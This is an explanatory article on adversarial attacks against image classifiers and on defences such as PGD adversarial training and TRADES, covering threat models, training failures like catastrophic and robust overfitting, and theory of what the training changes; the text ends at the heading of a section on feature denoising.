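# Feature denoising and adversarial training as defences against image misclassification attacks

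## Adversarial examples and origin-target attacks

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and an attacker can make them output a wrong label by changing a picture's pixels very slightly, in the right pattern, without a person noticing. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial training and feature denoising are two defences that often appear together. Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Feature denoising adds components that filter the network's feature maps, which are the grids of numbers its inner layers compute from an image. How well either defence works depends on the attacker's goal and how much the attacker may change the image.

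Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace them to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found a general method of attack, and one of them, led by Christian Szegedy, used it on deep image classifiers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe one case in which a slightly altered photograph of a vehicle was classified as an ostrich.

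For each image $x$, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit and written $z_c$ for class $c$, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, and the gap between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A gap of zero means the classes are equally likely, and a gap of 2.3 means one is about ten times as likely as the other. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. To do this, it uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the same method to calculate how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.

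### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defender to state a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, either no experiment can prove the defence wrong or a trivial experiment can.

Papernot and colleagues sorted attackers' goals into four types, which a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), illustrates with a stop sign. In confidence reduction, the network still outputs "stop sign", but with a lower probability. In misclassification, it outputs any other class. In targeted misclassification, the attacker wants a particular output, such as "go sign", and can use any input that produces it, even meaningless speckles. In source/target misclassification, the attacker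 wants the network to classify a particular input, the stop sign, as "go sign".

Origin-target misclassification is the last goal applied to whole classes. The attacker must get inputs from one chosen class (the origin) classified as another chosen class (the target). Carlini and colleagues use malware detection to show why a defender might care about only one such pair. The maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as benign, but may not care about benign programs that look malicious.

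Papers use the term "targeted attack" inconsistently. Many use it for any attack that succeeds only if the model outputs the attacker's target class. In experiments, that class is often one that no attacker would choose. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), for example, uses either the class that the network ranks least likely or a class drawn at random. A success rate over random targets is an average over many origin-target pairs, some easy and some hard. Older security writing used "targeted" for an attack on a particular input rather than towards a particular output, and *Security Matters* (2018) explains this confusion.

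NIST's taxonomy first classifies attacks by the property they violate (availability, integrity or privacy). Adversarial examples are integrity violations called "evasion" attacks, which target the inputs of a trained model rather than its training data. Vassilev and colleagues divide evasion into targeted and untargeted attacks but have no separate category for attacks defined by an origin/target pair. A defender who describes a threat in NIST's terms therefore still has to specify the origin class.

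A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs, sometimes with scores and sometimes just the final label. Black-box attacks are still practical, and Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, since images that fool the substitute often fool the real model too. Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume white-box access, following the old security principle that a design will not stay secret. Robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, but the reverse is not true.

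The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest amount by which the attacker may change any single pixel value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 allows each value to change by at most 4. This limit is a bound on the $\ell_\infty$ norm; other norms limit the total change instead. The budget must be small enough that the image's true label stays the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that on a 0 to 1 scale, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn any picture uniformly grey, so any claim that a defence beats random guessing at that budget must be wrong.

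### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains, with an argument that needs only addition, why changing pixel values by as little as four steps out of 255 can cause a model to misclassify an image.

Take a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant: $z_c(x) = \sum_i w_{c,i}\,x_i + b_c$. The margin of the origin class $o$ over the target class $t$ is then

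$$z_o(x) - z_t(x) = \sum_i d_i\,x_i + (b_o - b_t), \qquad d_i = w_{o,i} - w_{t,i}.$$

The attacker adds a change $\delta_i$ to each pixel value, with $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$, and the margin moves by $\sum_i d_i\,\delta_i$. To push it down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every pixel value whose $d_i$ is positive and raises every one whose $d_i$ is negative, each by the full ε. Every pixel value then contributes a fall of $\varepsilon|d_i|$, and the total fall is

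$$\varepsilon \sum_i |d_i|.$$

No change within the budget can do better.

Now some numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, which makes 150,528 values. Suppose the two classes' weights differ by only 0.001 at each one. The absolute differences sum to about 150.5, and multiplying by 4/255 gives a fall of about 2.4 logits. That divides the odds of origin over target by more than ten. An image on which the classifier favoured "stop sign" over "go sign" by ten to one ends up a shade on the side of "go sign". (The real figure is a little smaller, because a pixel that is already fully black or white cannot move further in that direction.)

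Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because the contributions mostly cancel. If each value moves up or down by 4/255 with equal probability, the margin typically shifts by about 0.006 logits. An adversarial perturbation shifts it nearly 400 times as much because its changes are coordinated.

The formula also shows why some pairs of classes are easier to attack than others. The smallest budget that closes the gap on a given image is its starting margin divided by $\sum_i |d_i|$. Two similar classes may start with a small margin, but their weights may also be nearly the same, so a given budget changes the margin less. If the weight differences in the example were halved, the same budget would change the margin by only 1.2 logits. The target also has to score higher than every other class, not just the origin. A change that puts "go sign" above "stop sign" may put "yield sign"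 above both.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough over short distances, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easier. Their clearest experiment used a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, which misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of attacked ones. The attack had a large budget, 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, though people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. The same one-step method also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network, gave to a photograph, with a budget of only 0.007, which is less than 2 on a 0 to 255 scale.

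### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one big step can overshoot. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio took many small steps instead (*Adversarial examples in the physical world*, 2016). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started the search from random points within the budget, and argued that this attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is about as strong as any that relies on gradients alone (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017). In each round, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount α, up or down according to the gradient's sign. The projection step, written Π below, then clips any value more than ε from the original, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.

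The untargeted form climbs the loss on the correct label $y$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left[x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)\right]$$

The targeted form descends the loss on the attacker's label $t$:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left[x^k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, t)\right)\right]$$

Untargeted and targeted attacks differ only in the label they use and the sign of the gradient step. An origin-target attack is a targeted attack applied only to images of the origin class. Adversarial training runs the same attack loop inside its training loop to produce the adversarial images the model learns from.

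Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1/255 per round and ran just enough rounds to reach the edge of the budget, or five rounds for a budget of 4/255. Serious tests now use far more rounds. Carlini and colleagues say attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 rounds to converge with a budget of 8/255.

The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks matters a lot on a dataset like ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks there often produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. When they targeted the least likely class instead, they got more striking errors, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. A defence could stop every attack of this second kind and still fail against untargeted ones.

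### Reading the scores

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack. The target success rate is the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. For one pair of classes, *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a study of radio-signal classifiers, expresses this rate as the number of attacked source-class inputs that the model labels as the target, divided by the number of all source-class inputs.

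Robust accuracy and target success rate do not sum to 100%, because an attacked image can land in a third class. Here are invented counts for 100 images of stop signs, with "speed limit" as the target:

| | Stop sign (correct) | Speed limit (target) | Any other class | Accuracy | Target success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92 | 1 | 7 | 92% (clean) | – |
| Untargeted PGD | 40 | 12 | 48 | 40% (robust) | 12% |
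| Origin-target PGD | 55 | 25 | 20 | 55% (robust) | 25% |

If a defender reports only the 25% in the last row, readers may infer that the model got the other 75% right, when 20 of those answers were wrong. The last two rows also show that the same model can have two robust accuracies. The origin-target attacker uses the budget to cause one particular error, so some images that would otherwise have been misclassified as another class stay correct. A robust accuracy therefore means little without knowing the kind of attack used.

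Robustness to untargeted attacks is a stronger property than robustness to origin-target attacks. If no allowed change makes a model misclassify a stop sign, then none makes it output "speed limit". The converse does not hold, because a model can resist all attacks from "stop sign" to "speed limit" and still be vulnerable to attacks from "stop sign" to "yield". Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so under the best possible attacks, the target success rate for a pair cannot exceed 100% minus the untargeted robust accuracy on the origin class. Calculating this limit requires the robust accuracy for that class, but papers usually report an average over all classes, which can hide one very weak class.

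A second, more serious problem is that the implication holds for the model's true robustness, while an experiment only measures how often one attack failed. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an untargeted attack can miss errors that a targeted one finds. The input is a single number, and the classifier is linear with three classes. Within the budget, moving the input in one direction reaches a wrong class, while moving it in the other raises a wrong class's score but never by enough to cause an error. An untargeted attack that moves towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest goes in the wrong direction from half of all random starting points, so with two tries it succeeds 75% of the time. A targeted attack that tries each wrong class in turn always succeeds.

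They repeated the exercise a million times with random linear classifiers. On inputs where an attack was possible, the ordinary method with two tries found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong class was within reach. This is a concern when testing a good defence, which leaves few wrong classes within reach. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend running both kinds of attack. If the table above had shown higher accuracy under the untargeted attack than under the origin-target one, it would have meant that the untargeted attack was working poorly.

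### Do real attackers work this way?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, think that real attackers mostly do not need to make their changes imperceptible. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to do so, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate heavy cropping. Spammers make their images from scratch. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, and unlike doctoring the sign, this takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

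They also doubt that a per-pixel budget captures what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible but exceeds most budgets. An attacker who may choose the input can skip the perturbation and submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which is easier when a defence lowers clean accuracy. They tested the model from Mądry and colleagues, then the best defended for handwritten digits, by altering only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change. Its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also caused a misclassification, after a median of six tries.

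Evidence from the field has since supported their argument. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, and none had run an optimisation.

Defenders of the small-perturbation setting concede much of this. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited, but they argue that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too, so the test is worth passing even if no real attacker uses such changes. They also argue that, even without an attacker, a deliberate search for the worst case can expose flaws that random testing misses. A system that fails once in a billion cases will look perfect in a million random trials. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness against well-defined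 attackers as a "stepping stone". Ian Goodfellow co-wrote the critical paper but partly dissented in it, arguing that what matters for security is whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models, and that small perturbations produce such errors. The attacks can also work on printed images. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

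The argument from Carlini and colleagues is the best of these, but it only justifies relying on bad scores. A bad score under a small budget is a problem whoever the attacker is, while a good score only covers attackers who stay within the budget. The digit model was the best in its class but fell to 0% outside its budget. The assumption about the attacker's goal is more realistic than the one about the budget, because phishers and malware writers do need a particular kind of input to be classified as "benign", however much they are willing to change the pixels or the code.

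## Training a classifier on adversarial examples

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss on its training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst versions of those images that an attacker could make within the budget. With θ for the network's weights, δ for the change to an image $x$, and $L$ for the cross-entropy loss on the correct label $y$, the training problem is

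$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Researchers call this the min-max objective. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss the most, and the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the true maximum loss for an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed change, so none of them can alter the predicted label.

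Nobody can compute that maximum for a large network. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, note that finding the best adversarial example is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. Training therefore uses an attack, usually PGD, to find a loss that an attacker can reach, though it may be well below the maximum. This gap causes several of the failures described below.

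### The training loop

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the standard procedure as pseudocode. For each batch of training images, often 128 or 256 of them, the program does the following:

1. It starts from the clean images, or adds a random change between −ε and +ε to every pixel value.
2. It runs N rounds of untargeted PGD against the network's current weights, clipping the change to the budget after each round.
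3. It computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels and moves the weights one step to lower it.
4. It discards the attacked images and draws the next batch.

Training needs new adversarial examples as the weights change, because examples made for earlier weights may no longer fool the network. Each weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, ignoring how the attack would change if the weights were slightly different. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that this is because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere.

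Each PGD round requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so seven rounds plus the weight update take about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues timed the public code of Mądry and colleagues, which uses seven rounds, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Training took 4,966 minutes, or almost three and a half days.

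### From one step to many

Szegedy's group had already trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, but their attack was too slow for extensive experiments. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step of size ε, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a training loss that gave equal weight to the clean image and the attacked one. On handwritten digits, this adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits, which it rarely does on harder images.

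The 17.9% figure comes from testing with the same one-step attack that the network had trained on. Networks trained on single steps failed when Kurakin and colleagues attacked them with many small steps instead. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, describes how a defence once thought robust to white-box attacks turned out to rely on gradient masking, where gradients mislead an attack although adversarial examples still exist. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues used the multi-step attack during training and dropped the half of the loss computed on clean images. Stronger attacks have since defeated many other defences from those years, but this method, known as PGD training, has kept much of its robustness.

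### How many steps, and gradient masking

Qin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They then tested each model with a strong attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

| PGD steps in training | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 0% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 45.91% | 87.7% |
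| 8 | 46.03% | 87.2% |
| 16 | 46.14% | 86.8% |

Robust accuracy rises sharply when the attack used in training goes from two steps to four, then barely changes. Going from 4 steps to 16 quadruples the attack's computation and adds 0.23 points, which could easily be noise. The models that fail to resist attacks have only slightly lower clean accuracy, by a few points, so clean accuracy is a weak sign of the failure.

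A network can train successfully against an attack and still have no robustness, because training lowers the loss only at the points that the attack reaches. The network can become robust by lowering the loss everywhere within the perturbation budget, or it can bend the loss surface so that the attack finds only harmless perturbations and misses the harmful ones.

Suppose an image has one pixel, whose brightness an attacker may change by up to 8. At the original brightness, the loss is 0.2 and rises by 0.02 per unit. A single-step attack follows this slope straight to +8, where the loss is only 0.1. The loss reaches a peak of 4 at +3, where the correct class has a probability of about 2%. The single-step attack misses this peak, but an attack that follows the slope one unit at a time finds it.

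Qin and colleagues measure this kind of bending with the local linearity measure:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)\right|.$$

The last two terms inside the bars subtract a straight-line prediction of the loss, based on its value and slope at the original image. So γ is the largest error of that prediction anywhere within the budget. In the toy case, the prediction at +3 is 0.26 and the true loss is 4, so γ is at least 3.74. In the real networks, γ was around 10 after training with one or two steps and around 0.1 after training with four or more.

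When γ is small, the gradient predicts the loss well across the whole neighbourhood, so a gradient attack should come close to the true worst case. But the network may still not be robust, because the loss can be nearly linear and steep. Qin and colleagues prove that no allowed change δ can move the loss by more than $|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma$, so a robust network needs a gentle slope as well as a small γ. They search for the maximum that defines γ with 50 steps of a gradient method, so the measured γ is a lower bound, and a sufficiently jagged loss surface could make this search fail too.

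Penalising the bending gives the best evidence that it is the problem. Qin and colleagues trained a network to keep both its clean loss and γ low, using only two steps for the inner search. It reached 44.50% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for ordinary two-step adversarial training. On ImageNet, a version that also penalised the slope trained in 7 hours on 128 TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for 30-step adversarial training. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for the 30-step method.

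Masking can also be partial. One of Qin and colleagues' ordinary adversarially trained networks kept 53.96% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack but only 48.79% when the attack tried each wrong class separately. Their network trained for local linearity lost less than two percentage points in the same comparison. The researchers suspect that standard adversarial training leaves a little masking even when it works.

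### Where the attack starts, and cheaper training

The zeros in the table don't prove that single-step training is hopeless. Wong and colleagues got it to work mostly by changing the starting point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they tested each model with 50-step PGD, restarted ten times:

| Single-step training | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the clean image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
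| Start from the previous batch's change | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Random start | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random start | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random start | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Their explanation fits both zeros. A full step from the clean image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε. A step of 16/255 from a random start overshoots these limits, and clipping brings the change back to exactly +ε or −ε. In both cases the network never trains on changes between the two limits. A random start with a moderate step also produces those intermediate changes.

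Testing with PGD can give misleading results, but an exact method from formal verification can prove whether any adversarial example exists within the budget. On small digit classifiers, with a budget of 0.1 on a 0 to 1 scale, this method certified 96.8% of images for the network trained on single-step attacks and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Single-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in networks small enough to verify.

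The paper describes single-step training as equally effective as PGD training, which slightly overstates its results. In its own comparison, seven-step PGD with the same accelerated schedule reached 50.69% robust accuracy, over four points more than the best single-step run. Much of the speed-up also came from changes unrelated to the attack. Single-step training took about 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy and PGD training took about 17. PGD training had previously taken days, and the reduction came mostly from a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. An older shortcut, "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights, also took about 17 minutes.

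### Which label the attack uses

The min-max objective uses an untargeted attack during training, which is the natural choice if the defender wants to prevent errors of any kind. A targeted attack cannot raise the loss on the correct label more than the best untargeted attack can, so a network trained only against targeted attacks has an easier task.

Training against targeted attacks is most useful on datasets with many similar classes, where untargeted attacks may often produce unimportant errors, such as confusing one dog breed with another. The ImageNet training recipe published with feature denoising uses targeted attacks, with a random target class for each image. A defender concerned about a single origin-target pair could attack origin images only towards that target, but this would not train the network to resist changes towards any other class.

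An attack can also work without labels, by searching for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, whether or not the original output was right. TRADES is the best-known method of this kind.

### Mixing in clean images: TRADES

Training only on attacked images tends to cost clean accuracy, which is one reason to keep a clean term in the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues simply averaged the two losses. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start instead by splitting the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

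$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The natural error counts images that the network gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error counts images that it gets right but which lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

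Here $f(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. (Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ.) The random start is essential this time, because at the clean image the two lists are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero and the attack would never move. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of random noise to the image first.

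A larger β buys robustness with clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured the exchange rate on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255, and 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β improves robustness at first with little loss of clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points, whereas raising it from 3 to 5 adds 1 point of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 2. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed.

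Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the trade-off is unavoidable. They divide a line into strips of width ε and give neighbouring strips opposite labels. A perfect classifier makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't increase its error rate. The example depends on the true label changing within the perturbation budget, which a sensible budget for images is supposed to prevent. It therefore shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but does little to explain why they conflict on photographs.

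With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% robust accuracy for TRADES, against 47.04% for the plain PGD model from Mądry and colleagues. Much of that gap later disappeared. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, reached 56.8% with plain PGD training by stopping when robust accuracy peaked. When Qin and colleagues trained models with both methods and attacked them by targeting each wrong class in turn, TRADES led by less than one point in two comparisons and by almost four in a third. Its more dependable advantage is probably that β lets users adjust the balance between robustness and accuracy on clean images.

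However, TRADES training can be unstable when β is low. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 ten times for each combination of settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was at least 8 points higher than under Square, a black-box attack that uses no gradients. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so a gap in that direction is a classic symptom of gradient masking. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every setting tested. With β = 3 and the default settings, seven out of ten were unstable. With β = 6, no more than one run was unstable at any setting.

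Two training runs differed only in the random seed. The unstable run scored higher on both usual measures, with 55.9% clean accuracy against 53.6%, and 28.7% robust accuracy under PGD against 24.4%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes Square, its accuracy fell to 10.4%, while the stable run kept 20.3%. Choosing by PGD score would have meant picking the model that was about half as robust under AutoAttack. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the problem more common. A defender who lowers β to protect clean accuracy therefore needs to test the model with a black-box attack before trusting the result.

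### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can work well for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then collapse. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero, even on the training images, but the network still resists the single-step attack and the training loss does not reveal the problem. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks the collapse of robust accuracy during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. When measured once per epoch, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive checks. With checkpoints every 25 batches, the fall took 75 batches. In a run with checkpoints every 100 batches, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% across the collapse, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

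The single-step attack and PGD initially push an image in similar directions, but they diverge before robustness collapses, which gives an early warning. The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 means identical) fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness collapsed only after that. By the end, the training attack was no longer useful, and the network was in effect training on clean images. Testing with a weak attack was worse than not testing, because a three-step PGD attack showed robust accuracy rising to 86% while the model was failing against the ten-step attack.

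Training does little to reverse the collapse because the training loss is nearly flat between the robust and collapsed weights. Pan compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust through the collapse. Along the straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its value.

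Several other recent explanations focus on the attacked images. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it, as in the one-pixel example above. A few of these examples appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevents it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the single-step perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that a network has learned to respond to in the same way each time. These accounts are compatible with Pan's, which describes what happens in the weights at the same time.

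*SORA* (2026) sorts the many proposed cures into groups that include random starts, larger noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and extra penalties in the loss. Pan's cure tests the network with ten-step PGD on held-out images after every epoch and, if the score has dropped too far below its best, replaces the weights with their running average. Pan's training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without this safeguard and in none of four runs with it. Average accuracy under AutoAttack in those four runs was 50.45%. On CIFAR-100, the safeguarded method slightly beat a multi-step reference with roughly half the computation. The reset works only if the averaged weights stay robust, so it fails in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well.

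### Robust overfitting

Multi-step adversarial training can also fail, but more slowly. Rice and colleagues found that after a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on attacked training images but raises it on attacked test images, which they call robust overfitting. This surprised people because ordinary deep networks usually do no worse on test images when they train for longer.

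On CIFAR-10 the best moment came just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% and then slid to 48.6% by the end of training. The same thing happened on other datasets, always with an $\ell_\infty$ budget:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
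| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

TRADES suffers from it too. Smoother learning-rate schedules gave smoother curves that still went down, and a lower peak.

Attacking the training images with PGD is an easy way to tell catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. A network with catastrophic overfitting fails on attacked training and test images alike, while one with robust overfitting does well on attacked training images but badly on attacked test images, which looks much more like memorisation.

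Rice and colleagues recommend early stopping, which means saving the weights regularly during training and keeping the version with the best robust accuracy. Standard penalties on large weights and several kinds of data augmentation did no better. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but the results varied widely from epoch to epoch. The figures in the "best" column are slightly too high because the best version was chosen using the test set. A defender should choose it using separate held-out images.

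Early stopping avoids the damage from robust overfitting without removing its cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and describes early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies. A shortage of data may be partly responsible, since *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that robust learning can need far more labelled examples than ordinary learning. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) suggests that robust overfitting occurs as the network gradually loses features that several classes share, and that catastrophic overfitting occurs when it loses nearly all of them at once. The evidence so far is a correlation, and a network that has lost its robustness would probably show many other changes too.

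### What changes inside the network

Adversarial training changes what a network computes. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret. To explain why adversarial training has such effects, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that it mostly cleans up the features that ordinary training has already found, rather than building new, robust features or deleting fragile ones.

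In their model, every input is a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise $\xi$: $x = Mz + \xi$, where the columns of $M$ are the patterns and most entries of $z$ are zero. Each input has one of two labels, depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the entries of $z$. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged.

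Under these assumptions, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives each neuron mostly useful weights plus a small "dense mixture" of almost every pattern in the dictionary. Gradient descent adds this mixture because every pattern correlates slightly with the label on average over the data.

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 perpendicular patterns, and a dense mixture of length 1 contains 0.01 of each. A clean input of length 1 uses only 49 of the patterns, each with a strength of 1/7 and a random sign. Its overlap with the mixture is typically about 0.01, because it uses few patterns and their signs mostly cancel. An attacker who adds a change of length 0.1 along the mixture raises the overlap by 0.1, ten times the typical overlap for a clean input.

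The theorem shows that ordinary training reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but nearly zero robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training, even with a simple gradient attack, removes enough of the mixtures to make the network robust against every change of the same size. No linear classifier can achieve this on the same data, which fits the common finding that robustness needs larger networks. The theory also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The mixtures come from the data and from gradient descent, so independently trained networks end up with similar ones.

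For real networks the evidence is measurement rather than proof. Allen-Zhu and Li compared each neuron's weights before and after adversarial training, using

$$\frac{|\langle w,w'\rangle|}{\|w\|\,\|w'\|},$$

which is 1 if the two sets of weights point along the same line and 0 if they are unrelated. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, two standard image classifiers, the values were high for most neurons, around 0.8 or more, whereas either set of weights had little in common with the random starting weights. That is what purification predicts. But in this experiment adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights, so some of the similarity comes from the starting point. Most of the recipes in this section start from random weights, where the comparison is harder to make.

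The theorem also predicts nearly perfect robust accuracy, with nearly perfect clean accuracy still achievable, but the results in practice were worse. Adversarial training raised the ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to a little over 42% and lowered its clean accuracy from above 80% to a little over 65%. Removing dense mixtures may well be part of what adversarial training does, but the theory doesn't explain the lost clean accuracy or the attacks that still succeed.

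## Adding feature denoising blocks

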